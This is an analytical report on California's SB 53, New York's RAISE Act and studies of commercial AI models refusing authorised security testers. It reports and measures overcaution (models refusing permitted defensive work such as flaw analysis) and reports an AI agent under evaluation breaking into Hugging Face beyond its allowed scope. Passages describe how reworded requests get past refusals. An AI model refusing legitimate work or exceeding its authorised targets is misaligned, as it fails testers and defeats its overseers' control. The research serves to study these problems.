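In early July 2025, Senator Wiener's new bill still had a separate list of "dangerous capabilities". One was the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July. This applied whether or not a person was in charge, so a model that could summarise the hospital tester's scan results would have qualified, because it could do the same for an intruder. The list had little effect by itself at that point, since a dangerous capability mattered only if it could lead to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

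Wiener then agreed to committee amendments that gave the list more force. Developers would have had to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as for catastrophic risks, and state what they would do when a model reached one. They would also have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model reached a threshold, even if nobody had been harmed. The committee wanted the law to follow what companies already did, and quoted Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's threshold was whether a model could "significantly assist" with high-impact cyberattacks by cutting their cost to a tenth or less. The bill would have let Google keep that threshold, but the bill's own definition had no such minimum.

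On 5 September Wiener amended the bill again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its 11 September analysis that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The amendments made dangerous capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so a capability counted only if it could lead to damage above the threshold. The cyber item no longer included the word "assist" and applied only when no human was meaningfully in charge. The amendments also removed the duty to report a first crossing. These changes helped testers more than any others in the bill's history, and they closely match a July letter from CalChamber and a coalition of technology trade associations.

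| Change by September 2025 | What the coalition had written in July |
|---|---|
| The separate list of dangerous capabilities goes | The bill's three overlapping terms for risk were confusing |
| "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" becomes an unsupervised cyberattack | Existing software can already "assist in a cyberattack", and the bill should leave out cyber threats |
| Publicly accessible information does not count | Leave out publicly available data |
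| Lawful activity of the federal government does not count | Leave out "federation operation", presumably a slip for federal operations |
| Harm does not count if a model combined with other software did not materially contribute | Leave out nonmaterial contribution |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | The definition of "employee" should not include contractors |

The committee did not record which letter led to which amendment. Wiener could also have taken some of the wording from SB 1047, whose final text already excluded accessible information and immaterial help. The coalition had asked him to leave out blackmail and theft by deception, but the law still covers extortion and theft by an unsupervised model.

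Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, complained more broadly that companies could face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". That objection applies to any rule triggered by a model's capabilities, yet the same letter asked for a threshold based on what models can do.

### What the exclusions are worth to a tester

Under SB 53, information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A published exploit would seem to qualify for this exclusion, though this is debatable if another AI model wrote it. The exclusion hardly matters for cyberattacks, because the cyber clause covers attacks a model carries out unsupervised and wouldn't cover a model explaining an exploit to a person. It matters more for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear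 weapons, where the law covers expert-level assistance to a person.

Under the federal exclusion, if a federal agency lawfully has an AI agent attack its own network to find weaknesses, the risk from that work falls outside the definition, whoever supervises it. A private firm that runs the same agent on a county hospital's network with the hospital's permission has no such exclusion. The legislature was evidently willing to exclude lawful work based on who does it, but nobody in the committee's record asked it to exclude authorised testing as well.

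Security testers may get more use from a section that doesn't concern cyberattacks. It requires a frontier developer releasing a new model to publish a report with the model's intended uses, any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use, and a way to contact the company. A small security firm could check this report before paying for a model that won't write exploits. The developer does not have to justify the restriction or respond to the firm's complaints.

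### A scan that runs overnight

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* welcomes the supervision condition because it clearly excludes tests directed by a human, but identifies a gap. An AI agent that scans a system by itself may run without meaningful human oversight, even if the system's owner has authorised the scan.

Suppose the hospital's tester spends the morning asking a model for commands, which she reads and then runs herself. The clause doesn't apply, because she supervises everything the model does. It doesn't apply in the afternoon either, when she lets an agent probe the hospital's servers while she watches and approves each exploit. At six o'clock she gives the agent the written scope, forbids it to touch the infusion pumps, and goes home. By morning, the agent has tested 300 machines and confirmed two flaws with nobody watching.

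The legislature defined neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack", so the tester has two possible arguments. The first is that she supervised the agent by setting its limits in advance, which is more convincing if the agent also had to stop and alert her when something unexpected happened. The second, stronger argument is that "cyberattack" ordinarily means an attack the owner has not agreed to. A court might well accept this, but the statute's wording makes it harder to argue. The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" applies only to the listed crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft, so the text does not require the cyberattack itself to be a crime.

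The damage threshold is the only part of the definition that certainly excludes the scan, which harms nobody. It would fail to exclude an authorised test only if the test went disastrously wrong, for example if the agent ignored its instructions and disabled pumps in forty hospitals. The law ought to cover that case. An agent could plausibly leave its permitted targets, since the one that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was undergoing an evaluation by OpenAI at the time. Any exemption for authorised scans would therefore have to leave out actions that go beyond the authorisation.

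In practice, a developer assesses a model's abilities rather than a particular use of it, and an agent that can scan 300 machines unattended could probably attack them unattended too. A developer that wanted to address exactly the risk in the clause would limit long unattended runs, perhaps by requiring a person to approve each exploit. This would slow overnight scans but would not hinder a tester working at her keyboard. The usual filters, which block requests based on their content, affect her much more, and the clause does little to justify them.

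### New York passes one text and replaces it

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The legislature passed a revised version in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. City & State (2025) reported that she had opened the negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) made the agreed changes, repealing the June text and inserting California's definition of catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

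| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed in June and signed in December | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Conduct by the model | What would be a crime under state penal law involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
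| Harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Main duty | Appropriate safeguards, and no release at unreasonable risk | Same | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of the cost of computing power used in training | $10 million | $1 million |

The changes to the human role helped testers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it, a tester who checked on her agent once an hour might still have been providing only "limited" intervention. In June the legislature changed this standard to no meaningful intervention. (Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* gives the older wording for the June text, which makes it look broader than it was.) Someone who only watches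 an agent is overseeing it but not intervening, so the 2026 wording protects her more clearly than the June wording did.

The rewrite also removed a protection for testers who have the owner's permission. The New York State Senate's June version did not mention cyberattacks. It covered model conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and New York's computer tampering offences depend on access without authorisation. A person who had the hospital's signed letter and ran the overnight scan by hand would not be committing such a crime. The June text therefore took the owner's permission into account through the criminal law, as Connecticut's act does more directly in its definition of a cyberattack. California's clause, which replaced that test, does not define "cyberattack".

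Testers probably gained more than they lost from the amendments to the RAISE Act. The June text required a developer to "implement appropriate safeguards" and forbade it to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also held developers responsible for harm done by other people if that harm was a foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's activities and better design or security could have prevented it. A company facing a $10 million penalty would have had a strong reason to block anything doubtful. The amended law requires developers to describe their safeguards and follow that description, and its penalty is much smaller.

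The rewrite also changed what developers must report. The June text listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and the critical failure of a model's controls as safety incidents if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If a researcher got past a model's safeguards and showed that it would plan an attack on a power grid, the developer might have had to report this to the state within 72 hours. The researcher might have welcomed the report because the company could not then ignore her finding, but the company would also have had a reason to describe her to the authorities as an unauthorised user. Under the amended law, an incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer.

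There is little sign that cyberattacks prompted the rewrite. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced "patchwork policy" for firms operating in several states. Hochul signed the act a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Uniformity was clearly attractive at that moment, and New York adopted California's undefined term "cyberattack" along with everything else.

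### Universities and people without one

Under the June text of the RAISE Act, accredited colleges and universities were not "large developers" to the extent that they were doing academic research. The final law still exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 has no similar exemption, as Gluck points out, and neither state exempts independent researchers.

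The exemption relieves universities of the duties of a company that trains frontier models. Under the June text, those duties applied only to organisations that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Neither an independent researcher nor a professor who uses a commercial model to look for flaws comes close to that threshold, and the developer may refuse them both. disclose.io cites the exemption as part of a trend towards trusting people with institutional affiliations, but it describes a pattern in vocabulary, not a mechanism that excludes anyone. The exemption would start to matter if developers used the same distinction to decide who gets access to a less restricted model.

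### Who wrote to the legislators

The California committee's September analysis of SB 53 came with a register listing 56 entries in support, including three under variants of the name Encode, the campaign group that co-sponsored the bill. Five organisations opposed the bill and four opposed it unless amended. No penetration testing firm, bug bounty company or association of vulnerability researchers appears on either side. HackerOne, disclose.io, the Hacking Policy Council and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are not listed. The entries closest to security research are from groups such as Redwood Research and Apart Research, which study the safety of AI models, and Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group.

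Timing may explain part of this. The supervision clause appeared in the amendments of 5 September, six days before the committee met on 11 September. The committee warned in its September analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. But the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", which was much worse for testers, had been in print since at least 8 July, and the objections to it came from the trade associations.

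Those associations did make some security arguments on behalf of the companies that build models. In July the CalChamber coalition compared publishing a developer's security practices to a bank putting a plan of its cameras online. In September it warned that criminals and foreign governments would want the confidential risk summaries that developers had to send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns someone who wants a model's help with a security test. By September the coalition had stopped complaining about the cyber wording, and its remaining objections were mostly about which companies the bill covered, modified models, whistleblowers and penalties.

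The bill's supporters included one person from an academic security centre, Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and studies how AI companies manage risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes her speaking for herself. She expected the bill to produce public information that would reveal threats early, but she did not discuss security testing.

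Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would formalise what Anthropic and other developers already did, and that without a law they might come under competitive pressure to "dial back" their safety programmes. disclose.io expects much the same effect but dislikes it, writing that the bills add "a reason never to loosen" the existing filters. Such a law may stop companies from dropping clumsy precautions as well as useful ones. Anthropic was defending safety and disclosure programmes in general and did not mention refusals of exploit requests.

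There is less public evidence for New York. City & State describes a negotiation between the governor and the legislature over a text that AI developers had already influenced in California. Its account doesn't establish whether a tester or a bug bounty company wrote to either of them.

### What security groups were asking for

While the two states were settling these texts, security groups were campaigning on behalf of people who test AI systems. The July version of SB 53 extended whistleblower protections to contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who assessed catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom's expert working group had suggested drawing on "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. After the coalition objected, Wiener removed contractors, and the committee noted that outside red-teamers and auditors had lost their protection as a result. An outside tester who discovers that a developer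 is hiding a catastrophic risk cannot rely on the act for protection if the developer retaliates.

Four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, HackerOne sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a letter titled *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (27 October 2025). HackerOne argued that the Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith researchers was too narrow for AI. The policy covers people who look for security flaws. It does not clearly cover someone who tests whether a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or treats patients differently by race, because these are not security flaws in the usual sense. HackerOne had already asked the department to extend the policy in April 2024. That month the department supported a copyright exemption for people who test AI models for bias, but it had not acted on the wider request. HackerOne now wanted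 the White House to lead an effort across agencies to protect good-faith AI research. The letter does not mention state laws or models that refuse to help defenders.

Earlier in 2025, HackerOne staff had joined academics in writing the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which came out of a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Cohen and Sherrets summarise its proposals in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form, under clear rules and with a safe harbour, and a central hub would collect and share the reports. A prompt that makes one company's model reveal patient records may also work on other companies' models, for example, and a hub could warn all of them at once. The paper also notes that many developers' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection,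 both of which researchers may need to do to find flaws.

When the federal government did not act, HackerOne asked companies to protect researchers voluntarily. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes the safe harbour that HackerOne launched in January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its AI systems, and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. In return, the company can display a banner on its HackerOne profile. The scheme also advertises HackerOne's business. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" and that companies were adopting AI faster than legal protections could follow.

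Johnson found that the leading developers kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI chose outside red-teamers by application and commissioned their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy required testing to be "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. An Electronic Frontier Foundation lawyer had objected to similar wording in the Justice Department's policy.

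None of this helps the hospital's tester when she asks a commercial model for an exploit. She already has the hospital's permission, and nobody is threatening to sue her. Neither a promise not to take legal action nor a broader Justice Department policy would require the developer to let its model answer her.

The gap remains even when the target is an AI system. If the hospital adopts HackerOne's safe harbour for its chatbot, the tester can attack the chatbot without fearing a lawsuit from the hospital. But if she asks a commercial model to write several hundred misleading prompts for the test, that model's developer can refuse the request or close her account for making it, because it has not offered her the same protection.

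Under both state laws, giving others access to a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not require the developer to publish a transparency report. As disclose.io points out, this exception covers testing the model itself but not using it to test someone else's system.

The flaw reports proposed in 2025 could indirectly help authorised testers whose requests AI models refuse. Such a refusal is arguably a malfunction, and a shared collection of them would show how often they happen and with which models. Cohen and Sherrets write about security vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes and do not suggest collecting refusals, but a hub that accepted reports of unintended outcomes could accept refusals too.

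## Experiments on whether AI models refuse defenders

Nobody has yet collected refusals from working testers, so experiments are the best measure of how often AI models refuse defenders. Two research teams published such experiments in 2026, and both found that models refuse a good deal of legitimate security work. How much they refuse depends heavily on how "refusal" and "legitimate" are defined.

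### Requests from a student contest

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 exchanges with AI models, each a single request and answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the contest, student teams keep a live computer network running while professional attackers try to break into it. The organisers have approved this, so a student who asks an AI model for help is an authorised defender. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers.

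The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Each exchange counts once in the total, so the models may not have answered the same requests. Some of the difference between their refusal rates could therefore come from the requests themselves.

Campbell and colleagues then searched the requests for eleven words that attackers often use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for phrases that claim permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized".

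| Requests | Share refused | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without one | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8% | 100–150 |
| Not claiming it | 11.6% | 2,250 |
| With an attack word and a claim of authorisation | 50.0% | 10 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published rates. If a share *x* of the requests contained an attack word, then 30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) must equal 12.2, which makes *x* about 5%, or some 120 requests. The same method shows that the 50% refusal rate probably represents five refusals out of ten requests.

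It also shows that about 255 of the 291 refusals went to requests without any of the eleven words. The researchers also trained software to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.572 when it used only attack words and claims of authorisation, and 0.827 when it used a numerical summary of each request's meaning. The models were apparently reacting to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, so a tester who deletes the word "exploit" may still be refused.

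### Does claiming permission make things worse?

Models were almost twice as likely to refuse students who wrote that they were on the defending team as students who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim signals that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to treat it as a warning sign because attackers use the same claim to trick them. The models may instead have refused those requests because of what they asked for, since people tend to explain themselves when they know that a request looks bad.

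To distinguish between the explanations, the researchers had a model rewrite requests without the claim of authorisation. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In their example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, as practice for a "competition try-out". Llama refused the original request but helped when the rewritten one mentioned a "challenge" and a wish to "enhance our skills".

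This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but the rewriting changed more than the claim of permission. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so some refused requests would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Sending the original wording again would have shown how many. The example also shows that an authorised student can ask for something that isn't defensive in any ordinary sense, since trying passwords across a whole network is a way of breaking in.

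### What the software counted as a refusal

The researchers used software to identify refusals rather than reading all 2,390 answers. It counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list, such as "I'm unable to". The list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", so an answer that told a student exactly how to block potentially malicious traffic would have counted as a refusal.

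Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had flagged 50% as refusals, while the researchers judged that 35% were. They agreed with the software on 80% of the answers, so about 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals, and the software missed about five others. If a third of the 291 refusals were false alarms, the overall rate would be closer to 8%, before adding any refusals the software missed. Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds and say the patterns still hold.

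The false alarms may also have distorted the differences between tasks. An answer about malware is far more likely to contain the word "malicious" than an answer about reading a log file, and the reported refusal rates were 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The highest rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening (tightening a system's settings). Attackers seldom want help with that, but good advice on it often warns, in nearly these words, that an open service "could be used for an attack", which may have triggered false alarms.

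Campbell and colleagues describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its score in the contest, but they report no result, so it remains unknown whether any team lost a server because a model refused a request. All three models date from 2024, and none is a good guide to how current models respond to testers.

### Three requests about one flaw

The current evidence comes from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November by researchers at Columbia University, UCLA and the company depthfirst. It makes three separate requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities.

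One of their examples is a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The first request, for *security analysis*, gives the model the source code and asks it to find and explain a flaw. A good answer would say that the program mishandles an error and can then write outside its allotted memory. The second asks for a proof of concept, which here need only make PHP crash. The third asks for an exploit that achieves something an attacker wants, such as remote control of the server. (In this benchmark "exploit" has that narrower sense, so a proof of concept is not one.)

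The researchers treated all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept were harder to classify because some are almost attacks, so three security experts rated them by how much more work it would take to misuse them.

| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
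| 2 | Limited control over the program | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A dangerous ability that still needs adapting to a target | An experienced offensive engineer | 80 |
| 4 | An attack, or something that becomes one after a trivial change | A competent engineer, or even a basic operator | 193 |

Pairs of experts gave exactly the same rating only about half the time, but 82% of the pairs of ratings fell on the same side of the line between levels 2 and 3, which the main results depend on. The researchers also tested the line by asking two models for an exploit with and without a working proof of concept. With the proof of concept, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 at level 4 and from 14 to 17 out of 24 at level 3. Neither model succeeded at level 1 in either case.

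### How a blanket rule scores 73%

The benchmark contains 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Of the safe requests, 430 are for analysis and 157 are for proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2. The benchmark's main measure, *refusal quality*, is the share of safe requests a model accepts plus the share of risky requests it refuses, minus one. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0.

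A crude rule that helps with every analysis and refuses everything else has a refusal quality of 0.733, because it accepts 430 of the 587 safe requests (73.3%) and refuses all the risky ones. The rule doesn't distinguish a harmless crash from a working attack.

The best of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. It behaved almost exactly like the crude rule, except that it also refused five analysis requests. The other 157 safe requests it refused were for the lower-risk proofs of concept. An example of this kind is a 259-character folder path that crashes the text editor Notepad++. A programmer who has just fixed the flaw needs such a path to test the fix, but an attacker would need major new research to do anything with it except crash the editor.

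Five of the seven commercial models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but they differed in how often they also refused analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests. Since it refused all 157 safe requests for proofs of concept, it must also have refused about 209 of the 430 analysis requests, nearly half. Those requests were to read source code and explain what is wrong with it, arguably the most defensive use of a model.

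The remaining two commercial models helped with some proofs of concept, but their refusals matched the risk poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk ones and 13% of the higher-risk ones.

Filters that providers run around their models caused 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by the commercial models, either by stopping the work or by handing it to another model. Saebo and colleagues counted a handover as a refusal. When the filter on Opus 5.5 passed a request to the older Opus 5, for example, they stopped the test there, although a real user might have got a usable answer from the older model. The figures therefore measure how often defenders lose the model they chose, including some defenders who would still have got help.

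They also ran each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 157 refusals out of 157.

### Telling the model who you are

Saebo and colleagues also tried introductions that a real user might write. In one, the user was doing a penetration test with a client's written authorisation. In others, the user worked on a company's security team or had homework for a graduate course. They used 50 of the 430 vulnerabilities, which gave 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones.

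The introductions made little difference for three of the five models. Every introduction, including the one about written authorisation, reduced the number of safe requests that Opus 5.5 accepted, from 39 to between 27 and 37. This agrees with the result of the student contest, and here the model was much newer and the rest of the request was unchanged.

GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, refused 42 of the risky requests without an introduction but only 16 when the user mentioned homework. A developer can reasonably treat typed claims as worthless and ignore them, since anyone can invent a graduate course. Becoming stricter with people who make such claims is harder to defend unless liars make them much more often than honest users do, which neither experiment measured.

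### The hospital tester's score

The benchmark's definition of a safe request excludes much of testers' professional work. The hospital tester's dozen lines of code, for example, would probably be at level 4, because an intruder could adapt them with one trivial change. Saebo and colleagues would count refusing her request as correct. Their experts had instructions to ignore any stated purpose, so her signed letter from the hospital would make no difference.

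The scale also ranks her request above many that sound more frightening. Simple web flaws tend to be at the top because they are easy to exploit, while a proof of concept that crashes an operating system may be level 1 because it is hard to turn into an attack. In its draft guidance, NIST looked at the damage instead and treated flaws in hardened software as more serious. A filter built on the benchmark's scale would help people who study memory errors but block many who test websites.

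All but the two most permissive commercial models refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests. Those five models also refused every exploit request, so an authorised penetration tester would find them less useful than these rates indicate.

The three open-weight models together refused only 15 of 3,870 requests. They also produced working results for 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check. This supports the complaint that attackers can get from an open-weight model what a commercial one withholds. The benchmark has no data on how many attackers actually switch to open-weight models.

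### Scoring a request by its content

If stated intentions are unreliable, a developer could judge a request by its technical content, weighing its defensive value against its danger. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Most of the team works at the AI security company Irregular, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for part of the work.

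Three leading models refused to help collect posts from a website that blocks automated visitors, but agreed to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase the logs. The models refused the second request too when it had a different introduction, although the actions were identical.

Experts using the framework rate a request on five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the hospital tester's request for code that fetches a single record. Linder and colleagues did not rate this request, so the ratings reflect only one reading of their definitions.

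| Dimension | Question | Rating of her request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the answer complete? | Meaningful: it does the main technical work, but an intruder must still adapt and run it |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could the attack do? | Medium: it could expose thousands of patients' results |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does the answer contain? | Apprentice: about one to three years' experience |
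| Defensive benefit | How much could it improve security? | Moderate: it confirms one specific flaw |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often do honest users ask for this? | Quite common |

The developer's choice of policy determines which ratings lead to a refusal. The strictest of the framework's three example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk, so it would refuse hers. The most permissive accepts all the listed combinations with medium risk and a meaningful contribution, so it would presumably allow her request. Under the middle policy, the outcome seems to depend on the defensive benefit. That policy refuses the listed combinations most like hers when the benefit is moderate, and accepts them when the benefit is significant and honest users often make such requests.

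She might earn the higher rating by asking for a scanner that checks forty hospitals' portals for this whole class of flaw. The scanner would protect more patients, but it would also do more of an intruder's work, so the rating for offensive contribution might rise too.

The framework is more useful than a list of banned topics because it makes a developer write down the harm a refusal would do. CyberDualEval's scale doesn't include that harm. But the framework doesn't solve the problem of authorisation, and isn't meant to. It gives the same request the same rating whether the tester or an intruder sends it.

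Linder and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about some ratings, especially how often honest people make a given request, and they recommend estimating that frequency from real data. They also acknowledge that the framework misses attackers who split a job into harmless-looking requests. They suggest checking sequences of requests as well, though NIST expects it to be hard to tell misuse from research this way.

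### Blocked during an attack

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented refusal is still the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events left by the AI agent that had broken in. The company's staff wanted models to reconstruct what the intruder had done and which passwords and keys it had touched. This required sending the models large quantities of real attack commands, which the commercial providers' filters blocked.

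The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what they say would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company, so a responder might prefer a local model even if commercial models never refused.

Hugging Face did not name the providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a Chinese summary by 鲍, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote in the Financial Times that the tool which failed was built on Anthropic's Claude Code.

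Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has a reason to publicise a case in which one succeeded. But it says that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it doesn't claim that the refusals let the intruder do more damage. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an attack. A small clinic is unlikely to have the hardware or anyone to set it up. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns responders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

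Other reports offer less evidence. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's threat research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams as they respond to attacks. Cisco sells incident response, so he knows the work and has a commercial interest in it.

A product engineer gives a more ordinary example in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). He asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line repair, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several working days and handing over identity documents. This is one man's angry blog post, and he isn't a security professional, but his experience is what one would expect from a filter that stops nearly half of all requests to explain a flaw.

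None of these accounts comes from a penetration tester, the person whom refusals of exploit requests should affect most.

### What would show an effect of the law

The evidence that commercial models refuse legitimate defenders is strong, but it is of very little use for judging legislation. The models in the student contest came out in 2024, before California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, so the act cannot have caused their refusals. Their developers had other reasons, such as fear of helping criminals and of the bad publicity that would follow.

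CyberDualEval is different because the commercial models it tested were on sale in late 2026, when SB 53 was in force and the European Commission could fine companies under the AI Act. The law could have affected its results, but the experiment does not separate that effect from others.

Filters seem to have become quicker to act. GPT-5.6 Sol processed about 26,500 tokens on average before a refusal, while the later GPT-6.1 Sol processed only 262. This could have happened without the laws, because models were getting better at writing exploits and the break-in at Hugging Face would have made most developers more cautious anyway. The federal government also took action against Anthropic's models, separately from the state laws. Dozens of security leaders warned in June that this action could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*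 (2026).

A useful study would compare companies rather than users in different states, since a company has little reason to run one filter for California and another for Texas. Each month, starting well before a law took effect, researchers would send the same authorised requests to the same model versions, both from large companies the law would cover and from developers too small for it to cover. If refusals rose while the model stayed the same, the provider must have changed the filter. Suppose refusals rose from 20% to 30% at the large companies and from 15% to 20% at the small ones. The common trend would account for five of the ten points, and the law might account for the other five.

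Even that estimate would be unreliable, because large developers tend to have the most capable models, which is itself a reason to tighten filters, and companies may act before a law takes effect. Researchers can no longer collect the 2025 figures for SB 53, since an old model tested today may be running with today's filter. Studying New York's act instead will not solve the problem, because its cyber trigger is identical to California's and companies that already comply will have little to change.

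Company documents might be stronger evidence than statistics. If a company wrote in one of the public justifications SB 53 requires that it had begun refusing exploit requests to meet its legal duties, that would be direct evidence of the effect researchers fear. Emails between a company's lawyers and the engineers who set the filters would be even stronger evidence, but they are unlikely to become public without a lawsuit.

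Whether refusals leave systems less secure is a separate question that is easier to test. The organisers of a defence contest could randomly give half the teams a model with its usual filters and the other half the same model without them, then compare how long the attackers stayed inside each team's network.

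## Vetted access and the export order on Anthropic's models, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI already had a scheme that relaxed its filters for defenders it had vetted, and Google later set one up. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

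### Who gets the less restricted models

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for Mythos. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes it as a head start for those who maintain software and infrastructure that billions of people depend on, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models. The programme had about 200 members in June, according to SC Media. That month the European Union also negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

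OpenAI opened its scheme to far more people. It launched the scheme in February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and in April began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but the most permissive model would at first go only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

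Two weeks later OpenAI announced that its next cyber model would go to "critical cyber defenders", who had to submit credentials and describe what they planned to do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Anthropic for placing similar restrictions on Mythos, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026).

| Scheme | Who gets in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that Anthropic chooses | Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards |
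| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Users who apply and pass checks | Fewer blocks on security work in Anthropic's ordinary models |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified individuals and security teams | Models that refuse less security work, with the most permissive kept for a smaller group |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Users OpenAI has vetted, by unpublished criteria | The advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra |
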